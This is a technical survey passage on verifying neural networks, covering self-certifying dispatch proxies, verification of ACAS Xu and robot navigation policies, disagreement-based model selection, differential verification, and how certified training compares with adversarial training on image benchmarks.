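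One hundred samples is a small set to compare against, and Chevalier and colleagues also discarded samples in which the neural network switched off so many lines that the follow-up program failed. Some of those may have been among the worst. The results also don't show how much of the unserved demand the network caused, since even the best switching decision might cut off many customers under the same conditions. The search did find a combination of loads that a human tester might not have tried. On the 14-bus grid, it raised most active loads to their maximum and lowered most reactive loads to their minimum, although engineers usually associate high reactive load with cutting off customers. The group suggests that low reactive load led the network to switch off more lines.

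### Checking each answer instead

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, argue that using worst cases to decide whether to adopt a network is resource-intensive and "overly pessimistic". They accept that worst cases are often orders of magnitude larger than averages. But if a network is excellent on nearly every input, it seems wasteful to reject it because of a few.

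They propose to check every answer as it is produced. One network predicts the station settings, and its final layers make those settings feasible, so their cost is at least the optimal cost. Another network predicts a solution to a related problem, called the dual, and the value of that solution is never above the optimal cost. If the two numbers are within 1% of each other, the predicted settings cost at most 1% more than the best possible ones, and the system uses them. Otherwise it calls a conventional solver. No one needs to know the worst case in advance, because the system only uses predictions that pass this check.

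This was about 925 times faster than running the solver on all 240,000 demand scenarios for a grid with 9,241 buses, with a guaranteed excess cost of at most 1%. A speedup this large is possible only if few scenarios need the solver.

This seems the better approach for this task, but it relies on two features that many tasks lack. The dual provides a certificate for each answer that takes little computation, and a slower method known to be correct can take over. The guarantee also covers cost but not speed. If an unusual day produced many scenarios like those at the edge of Venzke and colleagues' region, the system would repeatedly fall back on the solver, just when the operator most needed quick answers. Estimating how often that could happen requires knowing where the network does badly, and the average over ordinary scenarios helps little with that.

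## Can verification choose between models that trained equally well?

A developer who trains a network from twenty random seeds gets twenty networks and normally keeps the one with the best test score. When the scores are almost equal, that choice is close to arbitrary, yet D'Amour and colleagues found that such networks can behave very differently in use. If someone has specified a property the network should satisfy, the developer can use verification to discard every candidate that violates it. Otherwise, the developer can use verification to measure how much the candidates disagree on unfamiliar inputs and keep those that agree, hoping they agree because they are right.

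### An early case in aviation

The designers of ACAS Xu stored its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a problem for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks could replace the table with less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles a different combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, so the 45 are not alternative models for the same task. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

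Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Property 8 covers encounters with a large vertical separation in which the previous advisory was "weak left", a gentle turn. The network should then advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. After about eleven hours, the verifier found an input for which the network advised something else. This confirmed a discrepancy that engineers had already seen in simulations and planned to remove by retraining.

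Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier proved it for one network and found violations in 35. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they can give "clear of conflict" a bad score even if the intruder is far away. The designers decided this was acceptable. Using property 2 to select networks would have rejected 35 of them for behaviour the designers had accepted.

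### 780 policies for one robot

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues used verification to choose between networks that had performed similarly well in training. Each network steers a small wheeled robot towards a target without a map. It receives distances from seven laser sensors, plus the direction and distance of the target, and scores three actions: move forward, turn left and turn right. These networks, called policies, learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The group used three standard algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 policies from each. All 780 had reached the target in at least 96% of attempts during training.

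Three of the group's six properties concern collisions. If an obstacle is less than 18.5 centimetres away, either straight ahead or slightly to one side, and the other directions are clear, the policy must not choose "forward". The other three concern loops. If the robot turns right and then immediately left, it is back where it started. These policies always give the same output for the same input, so the robot would repeat the two turns forever. It can also get stuck turning in one direction, because twelve turns of 30 degrees make a full circle.

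A loop involves several decisions in a row, so the verifier has to reason about several copies of the network at once. The group simplified this by spacing the sensors 30 degrees apart, the same angle as one turn. After a turn, six of the seven readings each move to the neighbouring sensor, and one is new.

The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which the verifier found a violation.

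| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle slightly to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle slightly to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| At least one of these collisions | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Alternating right and left turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Endless left turns | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Endless right turns | 56 | 120 | 30 |

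Of the policies, 752 broke at least one collision property, and the verifier proved all three for the other 28. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed on all six properties. The figures for endless turns may be too low, because many of those queries timed out at 12 hours. The group tried the flawed policies on a physical robot and saw the same bad behaviour.

The proofs for the 28 policies rule out only clear-cut decisions to collide. Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if the score for "forward" exceeded the scores for both turns by a set margin. The margin they chose is larger than the gap between the two best scores in three quarters of ordinary decisions. But the robot moves forward whenever "forward" has the highest score, however narrowly, so some of the 28 policies may still collide. The 752 violations remain valid without the margin.

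These counts of policies also don't show the violation rate, which is the share of the input region on which a policy breaks the property. A policy that fails on one sensor reading in a billion counts the same as one that fails on half of them. Since every policy usually reached its target in training, many of the bad readings were probably rare there. A test that rejects 778 of 780 candidates also gives a developer no way to rank the 778. An estimated violation rate for each policy would be more useful for ranking them.

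A policy that never moves forward can easily pass the collision checks. The loop properties exclude some such policies, but a robot can be too cautious without getting stuck. The group therefore used a binary search to find how close an obstacle straight ahead had to be before a policy would not move forward under any permitted readings. For the two policies that passed every check, the distances were 0.42 and 0.88 metres. The more cautious policy would tend to take longer routes and might never reach a target close to an obstacle.

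The 780 policies came from only 156 training runs, because the group saved five versions from each run at different stages. Comparing these versions showed that further training can undo good behaviour. In 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO, one version satisfied a full-circle property and a later version from the same run broke it. The success rate stayed high throughout, so a developer who kept the last version would not have learned of the problem from it.

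A gradient search found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found. It found 671 of 761 violations in the Reinforce policies but only 405 of 765 in the DDQN policies, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that DDQN was much safer than Reinforce, when the two were almost equally bad. However, the search was weak because it started only once, from the centre of the region, and took 40 steps of 0.01, which is too short a distance to reach the most extreme target directions. Several random starts and larger steps would probably have found many of the missing violations.

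### Ranking by disagreement

The robot's designers could define a collision, but for many tasks nobody can write down the right answer for inputs unlike those in training. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to rank networks without knowing the right answers. They train several networks that differ only in their random seed, then look for a subset that agrees throughout a new input region. They call the idea behind this the "Karenina hypothesis", after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A task may have one good solution and many bad ones, so two networks that learned bad solutions independently would be unlikely to give the same answers.

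The pairwise disagreement threshold of two networks is the largest distance d between their outputs anywhere in the region X:

PDT(N₁, N₂) = max d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) over all x in X.

The disagreement score of a network is its average threshold with the other k − 1 candidates:

DS(Nᵢ) = (sum of PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) over all j ≠ i) / (k − 1).

In an invented example, three networks with one input have learned A(x) = x, B(x) = 1.1x and C(x) = x − ReLU(x − 1), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the new region runs from 0 to 10.

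| Pair | Largest disagreement between 0 and 1 | Largest disagreement between 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0 | 9 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 10 |

A and C are identical on the training inputs. In the new region, the disagreement scores are (1 + 9)/2 = 5 for A, (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 for B and (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5 for C. The procedure removes C, the network with the highest score. A and B then both have a score of 1, so the procedure stops and keeps both.

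With real networks, the verifier places two candidates side by side, feeds both the same input, and finds their largest disagreement by binary search. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. After scoring the candidates, the researchers removed the quarter with the highest scores, recalculated the scores for the rest, and repeated this until the remaining scores were similar.

### What the method kept

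The group tested this on three control tasks. In Cartpole, a network moves a cart to balance a pole on top of it. During training, the cart could travel 2.4 units to either side of the centre, while the new region allowed 10. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley, and the new region includes a more distant goal and higher speeds. Aurora, a network for internet congestion control, sets how fast a computer sends data. Sending too fast overloads the connection and loses data, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. In training, Aurora started sending at 0.3 to 1.5 times the connection's capacity, but in the new region it could start at up to 8 times.

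An extended version of the paper, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), added a task with known correct answers, in which networks add two of ten input numbers. The training inputs lay between −10 and 10, and the new inputs between −1,000 and 1,000.

All candidates did well under training conditions. The group ran them under the new conditions to find out which were good, measuring their average reward or, for the addition task, their largest error. Every network the method kept was good. The last column below gives the probability that the same number of networks chosen at random would also all have been good.

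| Task | Candidates | Good in the new setting | Kept | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 16 | 5 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 16 | 12 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Addition | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8.3% |

In Cartpole, the method removed all 11 networks that did poorly on the new platform, along with two good ones. For Aurora, the first four networks it removed were also the four worst. Mountain Car is weak evidence because most of its candidates were good. The addition task was easier than it looks because the group trained 50 networks and gave the method only the five best and the five worst. No single result is overwhelming, but the probability of getting all four by chance is only about 1 in 60,000.

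Oddly, for Cartpole and Mountain Car, where the output is a push to the left or right, the distance measure compares two networks only on inputs where both push the same way. It therefore ignores inputs where one pushes left and the other right, which seem to be the most serious disagreements. The method worked anyway, perhaps because networks that push in different directions on some inputs also tend to push with different force on others.

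A developer who can simulate the new setting needs the method less, because 20,000 simulated episodes were enough to show which Cartpole networks were good. Disagreement is more useful when nobody can simulate the new conditions or say how often each will occur. Aurora is closer to this case because its developers trained it on synthetic connections for use on the real internet.

### Did it need a verifier?

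Amir and colleagues also estimated the disagreements by gradient search, starting from the middle of the region. They tried three rules for removing networks, and all three left bad networks in place for Cartpole and Mountain Car. The search was especially unreliable for Mountain Car. For 47 of the 120 pairs, it could not find both an input on which the two networks pushed left and one on which they pushed right.

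Aurora has no such condition on the outputs, and the search did much better there. A version with repeated steps gave the same disagreement as the verifier for 104 of 120 pairs, and bad networks remained under only one of the three rules. On a second set of Aurora networks, which had trained on longer interactions, even a single gradient step removed every bad network under all three rules.

The group then used a simpler method, comparing the networks on 1,000 random inputs. For Cartpole, this kept the same three networks as the verifier, although the gradient search had failed on that task. For Mountain Car and the first set of Aurora networks, it kept some bad networks.

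The method needs disagreement estimates that put the networks in roughly the right order, which does not always require exact maxima. Random inputs can sometimes provide these estimates with a tiny fraction of the computation. The verifier needed 48,000 queries for Cartpole alone, some of which may have taken hours. Its results were the most reliable of the three, but a fairer test would have compared it with a gradient search that used many random starts, which the group did not do.

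### When agreement means a shared mistake

The Karenina hypothesis can fail. In the invented example, suppose the output controls a motor and should level off at 1. Then C is the only good network, and A and B share a mistake. The disagreement scores don't change, so the method still removes C and keeps two bad networks.

Amir and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing the networks that their method had removed. In all five sets, pairs of good networks disagreed less on average than pairs of bad ones. The gap was widest in the second Aurora set, where the average disagreement was 9.32 for good pairs and 25.3 for bad pairs. In the first Aurora set the averages were much closer, at 20.67 and 26.22. For Cartpole they were 4 and 8.44, but the method had removed only two good Cartpole networks, so the 4 comes from a single pair. These results support the hypothesis as a tendency, although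 good networks clearly differ from one another too.

Bad networks can also share the same faults. All 260 of the DDQN navigation policies could get stuck alternating between right and left turns, although they came from 52 different seeds. Of the Reinforce policies' 125 violations for endless turning, 120 were turns to the right. This suggests that a training algorithm can produce the same kind of fault repeatedly, though it does not prove that the policies fail on the same inputs.

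Candidates that differ only in their seed have the same training data, architecture and reward, and any of these can cause a shared mistake. Skin-cancer classifiers that have all learned to rely on surgeons' ink marks, for example, may agree about new photographs and all be wrong. The same could happen if the new region leads every network to extrapolate in the same direction. The method can work even when most networks are bad, as it did with Cartpole, where it removed all 11 bad networks out of 16. A bad majority becomes a problem when the bad networks agree with one another more closely than the good ones do.

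The method can also discard good networks because they solve the task differently. For example, one driver might pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both safely. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a single solution and cannot guarantee that the networks it selects are correct. Candidates with different architectures or training data should share fewer mistakes, although the experiments varied only the seed. Checking the selected networks against even a few known properties would also help, because a property can expose a mistake that all of them share.

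### An original and its copy

Disagreement is easier to interpret when one of the two networks is already trusted. Developers often shrink a network after testing it, by rounding its weights or removing some of them (pruning). They then need to know whether the smaller copy still behaves like the original. Differential verification tries to prove a limit on how much the outputs of two such networks can differ.

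Differential verification tracks the difference between the original network and its copy layer by layer. Bounding each network separately and subtracting the ranges gives very loose results, because it ignores the fact that both receive the same input. Suppose the original computes 2x and the copy 1.9x, for x between −1 and 1. Their outputs lie between −2 and 2 and between −1.9 and 1.9, so subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 3.9. The actual difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1.

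Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, illustrate the gain from tracking the difference between two networks directly, using a small network with two hidden layers and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the networks separately gives a range of −21.83 to 21.12 for the difference in their outputs. Tracking the difference with an earlier tool narrows the range to −3.11 to 2.56, and their own relaxations narrow it to −1.97 to 1.42. Adding a variable for the difference at one hidden unit lets some of the remaining error cancel in later layers, which narrows the range to −1.65 to 1.18. In a larger test, they cut the weights of the ACAS Xu networks from 32 bits to 16. The tool proved that the scores, which span a range of 1, never changed by as much as 0.05 in any of the regions tested. For a limit of 0.01, it ran out of time on only five checks. Every general-purpose verifier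 that Alberti and colleagues tried ran out of time on a similar comparison of two networks.

A small difference in scores does not guarantee the same classification. If the original gives "cat" 5.0 and "dog" 4.9, a copy whose scores differ by only 0.1 can give "cat" 4.9 and "dog" 5.0. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found that tracking the difference actually slowed down proofs that two networks always choose the same class. They proposed requiring the same class only where the original's confidence is at least δ. In that case, its highest score exceeds every other score by at least

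ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

At 90% confidence, this margin is about 2.2, so the copy must choose the same class if each of its scores differs from the original's by less than 1.1.

Their tool, VeryDiff, proved this property in 77 cases for networks that classify particle jets at CERN, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved it in 18. Some of the proofs covered only inputs on which the original was at least 99.99999% confident, which is a very limited guarantee. VeryDiff also produced more proofs that pruned digit classifiers stay close to their originals (352 against 175), but it found fewer counterexamples (62 against 110). A developer who suspects that a copy is faulty would benefit from running both tools.

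The same idea works for two runs of a single network. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check how much a network's output can change between any two similar inputs. When their bounds are too loose, they split the problem according to which run gives a unit the larger input. On 817 problems, this was faster and solved more cases than splitting on the sign of a unit's input in a single run. A developer could use such a check to rank candidate networks by how stable their outputs are, and each network's score would not depend on the other candidates.

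Differential verification is much less suited to choosing between networks trained from different seeds. It relies on corresponding weights being nearly equal, and Teuber and colleagues warn that its advantage may shrink as the weights move apart. Two separately trained networks can compute similar functions with completely different weights, leaving little for the method to cancel. Even for a compressed copy, a proof of equivalence only extends to the copy what developers already know about the original. If the original ACAS Xu network breaks property 8, a faithful copy will probably break it too.

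## How do models trained to be verifiable differ from ordinary ones?

A verifier can help a developer choose between finished networks only if it reaches an answer about them. It often cannot do so for ordinarily trained image classifiers, even around images where every attack fails. Researchers have therefore changed how networks are trained to make them easier to verify. This also changes how accurate the networks are, how they compute their answers and which images they get wrong.

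### Why a proof can fail where attacks also fail

Whether a verifier succeeds depends on how a network computes its answer as well as on what the answer is. Take two small networks, for x between −1 and 1:

ReLU(x + 1) − 1

ReLU(2x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) − 1

Both networks return exactly x. Interval arithmetic bounds the first network's output between −1 and 1, which is exact. In the second network, one unit lies between 0 and 4 and the other between 0 and 2, so the interval bounds on the output are −3 and 3. Seven copies of the second network in a row still return x, but the bounds widen to −129 and 255. No attack can push the output above 1, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this.

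Linear bounds would account for the cancellation in this example because neither unit switches between on and off within the region. But linear bounds also become loose when many units can switch. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, since it only rewards good answers on the training examples.

Networks trained to resist attacks can also be hard to verify. In adversarial training, each step attacks the current network and then trains it on the altered images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes of up to 2/255. It classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks. But a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images. For changes of up to 8/255, the network withstood the attacks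 on 41.62% of the images, and the verifier proved robustness for none.

### Penalising a bound

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss anywhere in the region around each training image. Computing this exactly is as hard as complete verification, but attacks and relaxations bound it from below and above:

L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_bound.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side. Early certified training minimised the right-hand side, and most current methods combine the two. The simplest, called MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average:

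L_robust = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound,

where L_bound comes from interval arithmetic. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, add the loss on unaltered images and a penalty on large weights:

L = (1 − w) · L_ordinary + w · L_robust + L_reg.

Suppose there are two classes, and the score of the correct one leads by 3 on the original image and by 1 after an attack. Interval bounds allow the lead to fall to −4. The usual classification loss, ln(1 + e^(−lead)), is 0.05 for the original image, 0.31 for the attacked one and 4.02 for the bound. If the bound's loss has a weight of α = 0.01, the mixed loss is 0.35, and with α = 0.5 it is 2.17. Even a weight of 1% has a noticeable effect because the bound is so pessimistic. Mao and colleagues found that these two weights worked best on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for changes of 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255.

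Giraud and colleagues' penalty for power networks is a form of the same idea, and Qin and colleagues trained their image models A and B with an earlier version of it.

Some methods combine intervals and attacks differently. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the input that an attack found, and TAPS uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest. Neither method computes a true upper bound on the worst loss, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

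### Why loose bounds can train well

Most of the successful methods train with plain intervals, the loosest bounds available. Mao and colleagues attribute this to how tighter bounds respond to small changes in the weights. One common linear relaxation uses the line a = 0 as the lower limit of a switching ReLU unit if the unit's input range extends further below zero than above, and a = x otherwise. If the range shifts from (−1.01, 1) to (−0.99, 1), the line switches from a = 0 to a = x and the bound can jump. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects, so these jumps interfere with training. Intervals avoid this problem because their ends move continuously as the weights change.

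Training can also remove much of the looseness, because a network penalized for wide intervals can learn weights that keep them narrow. In the earlier example, it would become more like the first network than the second.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* goes further and reports that training with tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results, which seems too strong. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter linear bound for the final output, did slightly better than pure interval training. It proved 57.11% of images robust, against 55.99%, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned both methods more thoroughly and found a much larger advantage, 60.94% against 55.99%, with ordinary accuracy also seven points higher.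 At 8/255, pure interval training was about one point ahead on images proved robust, while CROWN-IBP was 1.5 points ahead on ordinary accuracy. How much a tighter bound hurts therefore depends on the radius and on where in the network the method uses it.

### Three kinds of model

People often use "robust" for both adversarially trained models, which resist the attacks that have been tried on them, and certified models, which come with a proof of robustness for a stated share of test images. An ordinary model has had neither kind of training.

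The most useful comparison is CTBench, a benchmark by Mao and colleagues. They trained the same seven-layer convolutional network, with more than 10 million weights, by two adversarial and six certified methods. They tuned each method and gave the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. The datasets were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. For each setting, the table shows the certified method with the highest proved share and EDAC, the more advanced of the two adversarial methods. "Under attack" and "proved" are the adversarial and verification bounds, counting only images that the model classifies correctly. All figures are percentages.

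| Images and largest pixel change | Ordinary: accuracy | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: under attack | Certified: accuracy | Certified: under attack | Certified: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.58 | 98.95 | 99.16 | 98.58 | 98.52 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.51 | 95.02 | 98.56 | 94.66 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 89.18 | 72.42 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
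| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.95 | 42.48 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.79 | 33.16 | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

Certified training lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on digits. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy by 12 points at the small radius and 37 at the large one (8/255), where the certified model misclassifies almost half of the unaltered photographs. About 12 of those 37 points are lost to adversarial training, which makes the model resist attacks, and the other 25 to making the network provable.

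The adversarially trained model also withstands known attacks on more images in every row. Because it is more accurate as well, it looks like the better choice for many uses of photographs. The certified model is preferable when someone needs a guaranteed minimum robustness. Its true robust share on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is between 64.41% and 67.69%, whereas attacks on the adversarially trained model show only that its share is at most 72.42%.

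The benchmark lists the proved share of the adversarially trained models as approximately zero, but this figure is based on only ten images per model, and the verifier couldn't settle any of them. With so few images, the true share could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. De Palma's check of 500 images supports a figure near zero for CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, however, the verifier proved 17.4% for a similar network that withstood attacks on 34.17% of the full test set. It proved 32.6% for De Palma's certified model on the same 500 images, so certified training still helped considerably.

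Even certified models may need a powerful verifier. For the CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained with intervals alone at 2/255, interval arithmetic certified 54.22% of the images, and branch and bound raised this only to 55.99%. For the more accurate MTL-IBP network, interval arithmetic certified 0.62% and branch and bound 64.41%. That network took about 10 hours to train and about 75 to check.

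### Fewer switching units

Certified training also leaves branch and bound with fewer units to split on. Mao and colleagues estimated how many units can switch by making 50 copies of each test image, each with different random noise, and counting the units that were on for some copies and off for others. They call the result fragmentation because each pattern of active units gives the network a different linear formula, so more patterns break the loss surface into more pieces.

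Ordinary networks were the most fragmented. Adversarial training reduced fragmentation greatly, and certified training reduced it further. On digits at a radius of 0.1, the interval-trained network had about a third as many switching units as the adversarially trained one. Training for a larger radius did not always reduce the number further. Sampling with random noise can miss units that switch only in rare places, but for certified models interval bounds give an upper limit. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, sampling found that 0.97% to 1.53% of units switched, depending on the method, and the upper limits from interval bounds ranged from 1.26% to 3.42%.

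A smoother network is also easier to attack thoroughly, because the slope at one point gives better information about nearby points. This may partly explain why the attacked and proved shares of the certified models are so close. It is also a reason for some caution about the adversarially trained models, whose more fragmented surfaces may contain counterexamples that the attacks missed.

### Active units and regularisation

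A unit that stays off throughout the region does not widen the intervals, so switching units off is an easy way to lower the bound, though it may waste capacity. An unaltered image activates 42.99% of the units in the ordinary digit network and 35.79% in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Mao and colleagues conclude that certified models have sparser activity, but their detailed results are less uniform.

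On digits, two of the better certified methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, were more accurate than plain interval training at both radii, although they switched off more units than it did at radius 0.1 and fewer at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial methods kept more units active at the large radius, but no certified method did. In some settings, certified training left more units active than adversarial training. A low share of active units is therefore not a reliable sign of either a certified model or a poor one.

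Regularisation means any pressure in training that restricts what a network can learn. Mao and colleagues use propagation tightness to measure how strongly the intervals restrict the network. This is the half-width of the best possible bounds divided by the half-width of the interval bounds, calculated on a locally linear version of the network. In the earlier example, it is 1 for the first network and 1/3 for the second. A value near 1 means that the interval bounds are almost exact, which requires strong constraints on the weights.

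At the small radii, the models with the highest proved share had the lowest tightness, close to zero, and this ranking was perfectly consistent on both digits and CIFAR-10. Training these networks trades easy interval proofs for accuracy, so the difficult proofs are left to branch and bound. At the large radii, all the certified models were much tighter, and tightness no longer had a clear relationship with the proved share. Relaxing the constraint too far at these radii could make the network impossible to verify, which fits the much larger weight on the bound at 8/255.

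### The same images fail

Mao and colleagues also compared which test images the six certified models failed on. A model failed on an image if it misclassified the image, or if it classified the image correctly but the verifier could not prove robustness around it. If the models failed independently, all six would fail on very few of the same images.

| Images and radius | Proved for none of the six: found | Expected if independent | Proved for all six: found | Expected if independent |
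|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so more than half of the CIFAR-10 images failed under every method at the larger radius. A weakness in one verifier is unlikely to explain this, because a second verifier gave a different result on only 15 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. Networks of different depth also failed on many of the same digits.

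Some images are probably hard for any model, such as a badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Ordinary networks also tend to fail on the same images as each other, so independence is a very weak standard of comparison. The results show that combining several certified models would help with fewer images than if their failures were independent. They do not show that certified training makes models more alike, because Mao and colleagues did not count the shared errors of ordinary or adversarially trained networks in the same way.

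### Shifted data

A proof covers only small changes to each pixel, but the training might also help with other distortions. Mao and colleagues tested this on digits with 15 kinds of corruption that none of the models had seen in training, and on a similarly corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They divided each model's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones.

By this measure, certified training often helped with blur, noise and pixelation. It did worse than ordinary training on brightness and contrast changes, which push the whole image outside the small region. It did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to their edges, but worse on digits with a stripe across them. The training radius usually mattered little, and the models with the most proofs did not reliably perform best on corrupted data.

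The ratio is reasonable for digits, where all the models have similar clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 it makes weak models look better than they are. The certified model for 8/255 gets 54.28% of clean photographs right. An ordinary model that kept only 60% of its 91.27% accuracy would get 54.8% of the corrupted photographs right, more than the certified model would even if corruption didn't lower its accuracy. Someone choosing a model for bad weather or a poor camera needs to know its actual accuracy on such images.

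### The best results so far

Every certified method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for proofs, so a single result can make a method look better or worse than it is. Kaulen and colleagues searched 300 settings per method and radius, then kept those where neither ordinary nor certified accuracy could improve without the other getting worse. Two other groups trained a certified network, the student, to imitate an adversarially trained one, the teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to match the teacher's internal values. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the student to match its probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's on clean ones.

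The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by the proved share, in percent. The first row is there for history.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training as published in 2021 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| SABR, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96 / 64.11 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
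| CC-Dist, average of six runs | 81.59 / 64.43 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

No method is best on both measures. On CIFAR-10, the four newer results differ by less than one point in the proved share, which is close to the variation between training runs. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP is clearly ahead on the proved share and CC-Dist on ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which is considerably harder, De Palma reports ordinary accuracy of 28.62% and a proved share of 14.12%. The adversarially trained teacher had an ordinary accuracy of 40.30%.

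At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, proved accuracy has barely risen, from 34.97% with interval training in 2021 to 35.84% with AD-CERT, although ordinary accuracy rose from 48.94% to 53.69%. SortNet, which uses a different design, reaches 40.39% proved accuracy and 54.84% ordinary accuracy. Its structure prevents any class score from changing by more than the largest pixel change, so the prediction cannot change if the top class leads by more than twice that amount. On TinyImageNet, however, SortNet's proved accuracy is only 18.18%.

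Networks with such a built-in limit, called Lipschitz networks, can be made much larger when the distance is Euclidean (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained models with one to two billion weights on full-size ImageNet and raised the proved share by up to eight points over earlier Lipschitz models. The limit again restricts what the network can learn, and *LiST* (2026) notes that a rigid limit often prevents the large leads a proof needs. Results for these Lipschitz networks are not comparable with those in the table, because a Euclidean region and a per-pixel region contain different images.

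All the figures in this field are probably somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers commonly choose their settings on the test set, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. When they used a separate validation set for CIFAR-10, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images, since they took the validation set from the training data.

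### Comparing models at equal accuracy

A certified model might differ from an ordinary one because of its special training or because it is less accurate. None of these studies separates the two explanations by comparing models with the same ordinary accuracy. One could train an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on few enough images that its accuracy falls to 79%, then compare its switching units, active units and behaviour on corrupted photographs with those of an equally accurate certified network.

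In Kaulen and colleagues' results, certified methods with about 55% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 differ little in the share of images proven robust at a radius of 8/255: 33.77% for CROWN-IBP, 34.49% for MTL-IBP and 34.96% for SABR. Earlier papers reported much larger differences, partly because they tuned the older methods poorly.

The most closely matched adversarially trained and certified models are the AD-CERT teacher and student for digits at 0.1. On 10,000 test images, the adversarially trained teacher has 99.47% ordinary accuracy and 98.97% under attack, and the certified student has 99.25% and 98.55%. A developer who tested and attacked both models would see little difference, but the verifier proved 98.53% of the test images for the student and none of the ten it tried for the teacher.

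The teacher may be just as robust as the student, in which case the only practical difference is that the student's robustness can be proved. The proof doesn't change the weights. The lower accuracy, smoother surface and changed response to corrupted images all come from the training, so a network trained this way would have them even if nobody ever ran a verifier on it. Training also makes some certified networks ignore changes that should alter the answer.

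### Which classes pay

An average loss of 37 points could fall evenly on all ten CIFAR-10 classes or mostly on a few. Evidence on this comes mainly from adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues found that cats were much more vulnerable to attack than other CIFAR-10 classes, even though every class had the same number of training images. Ordinary models already performed unevenly across classes, and adversarial training tended to widen the gap. According to *GF-Score* (2026), the share of images that withstand attack can vary by more than 30 points between classes.

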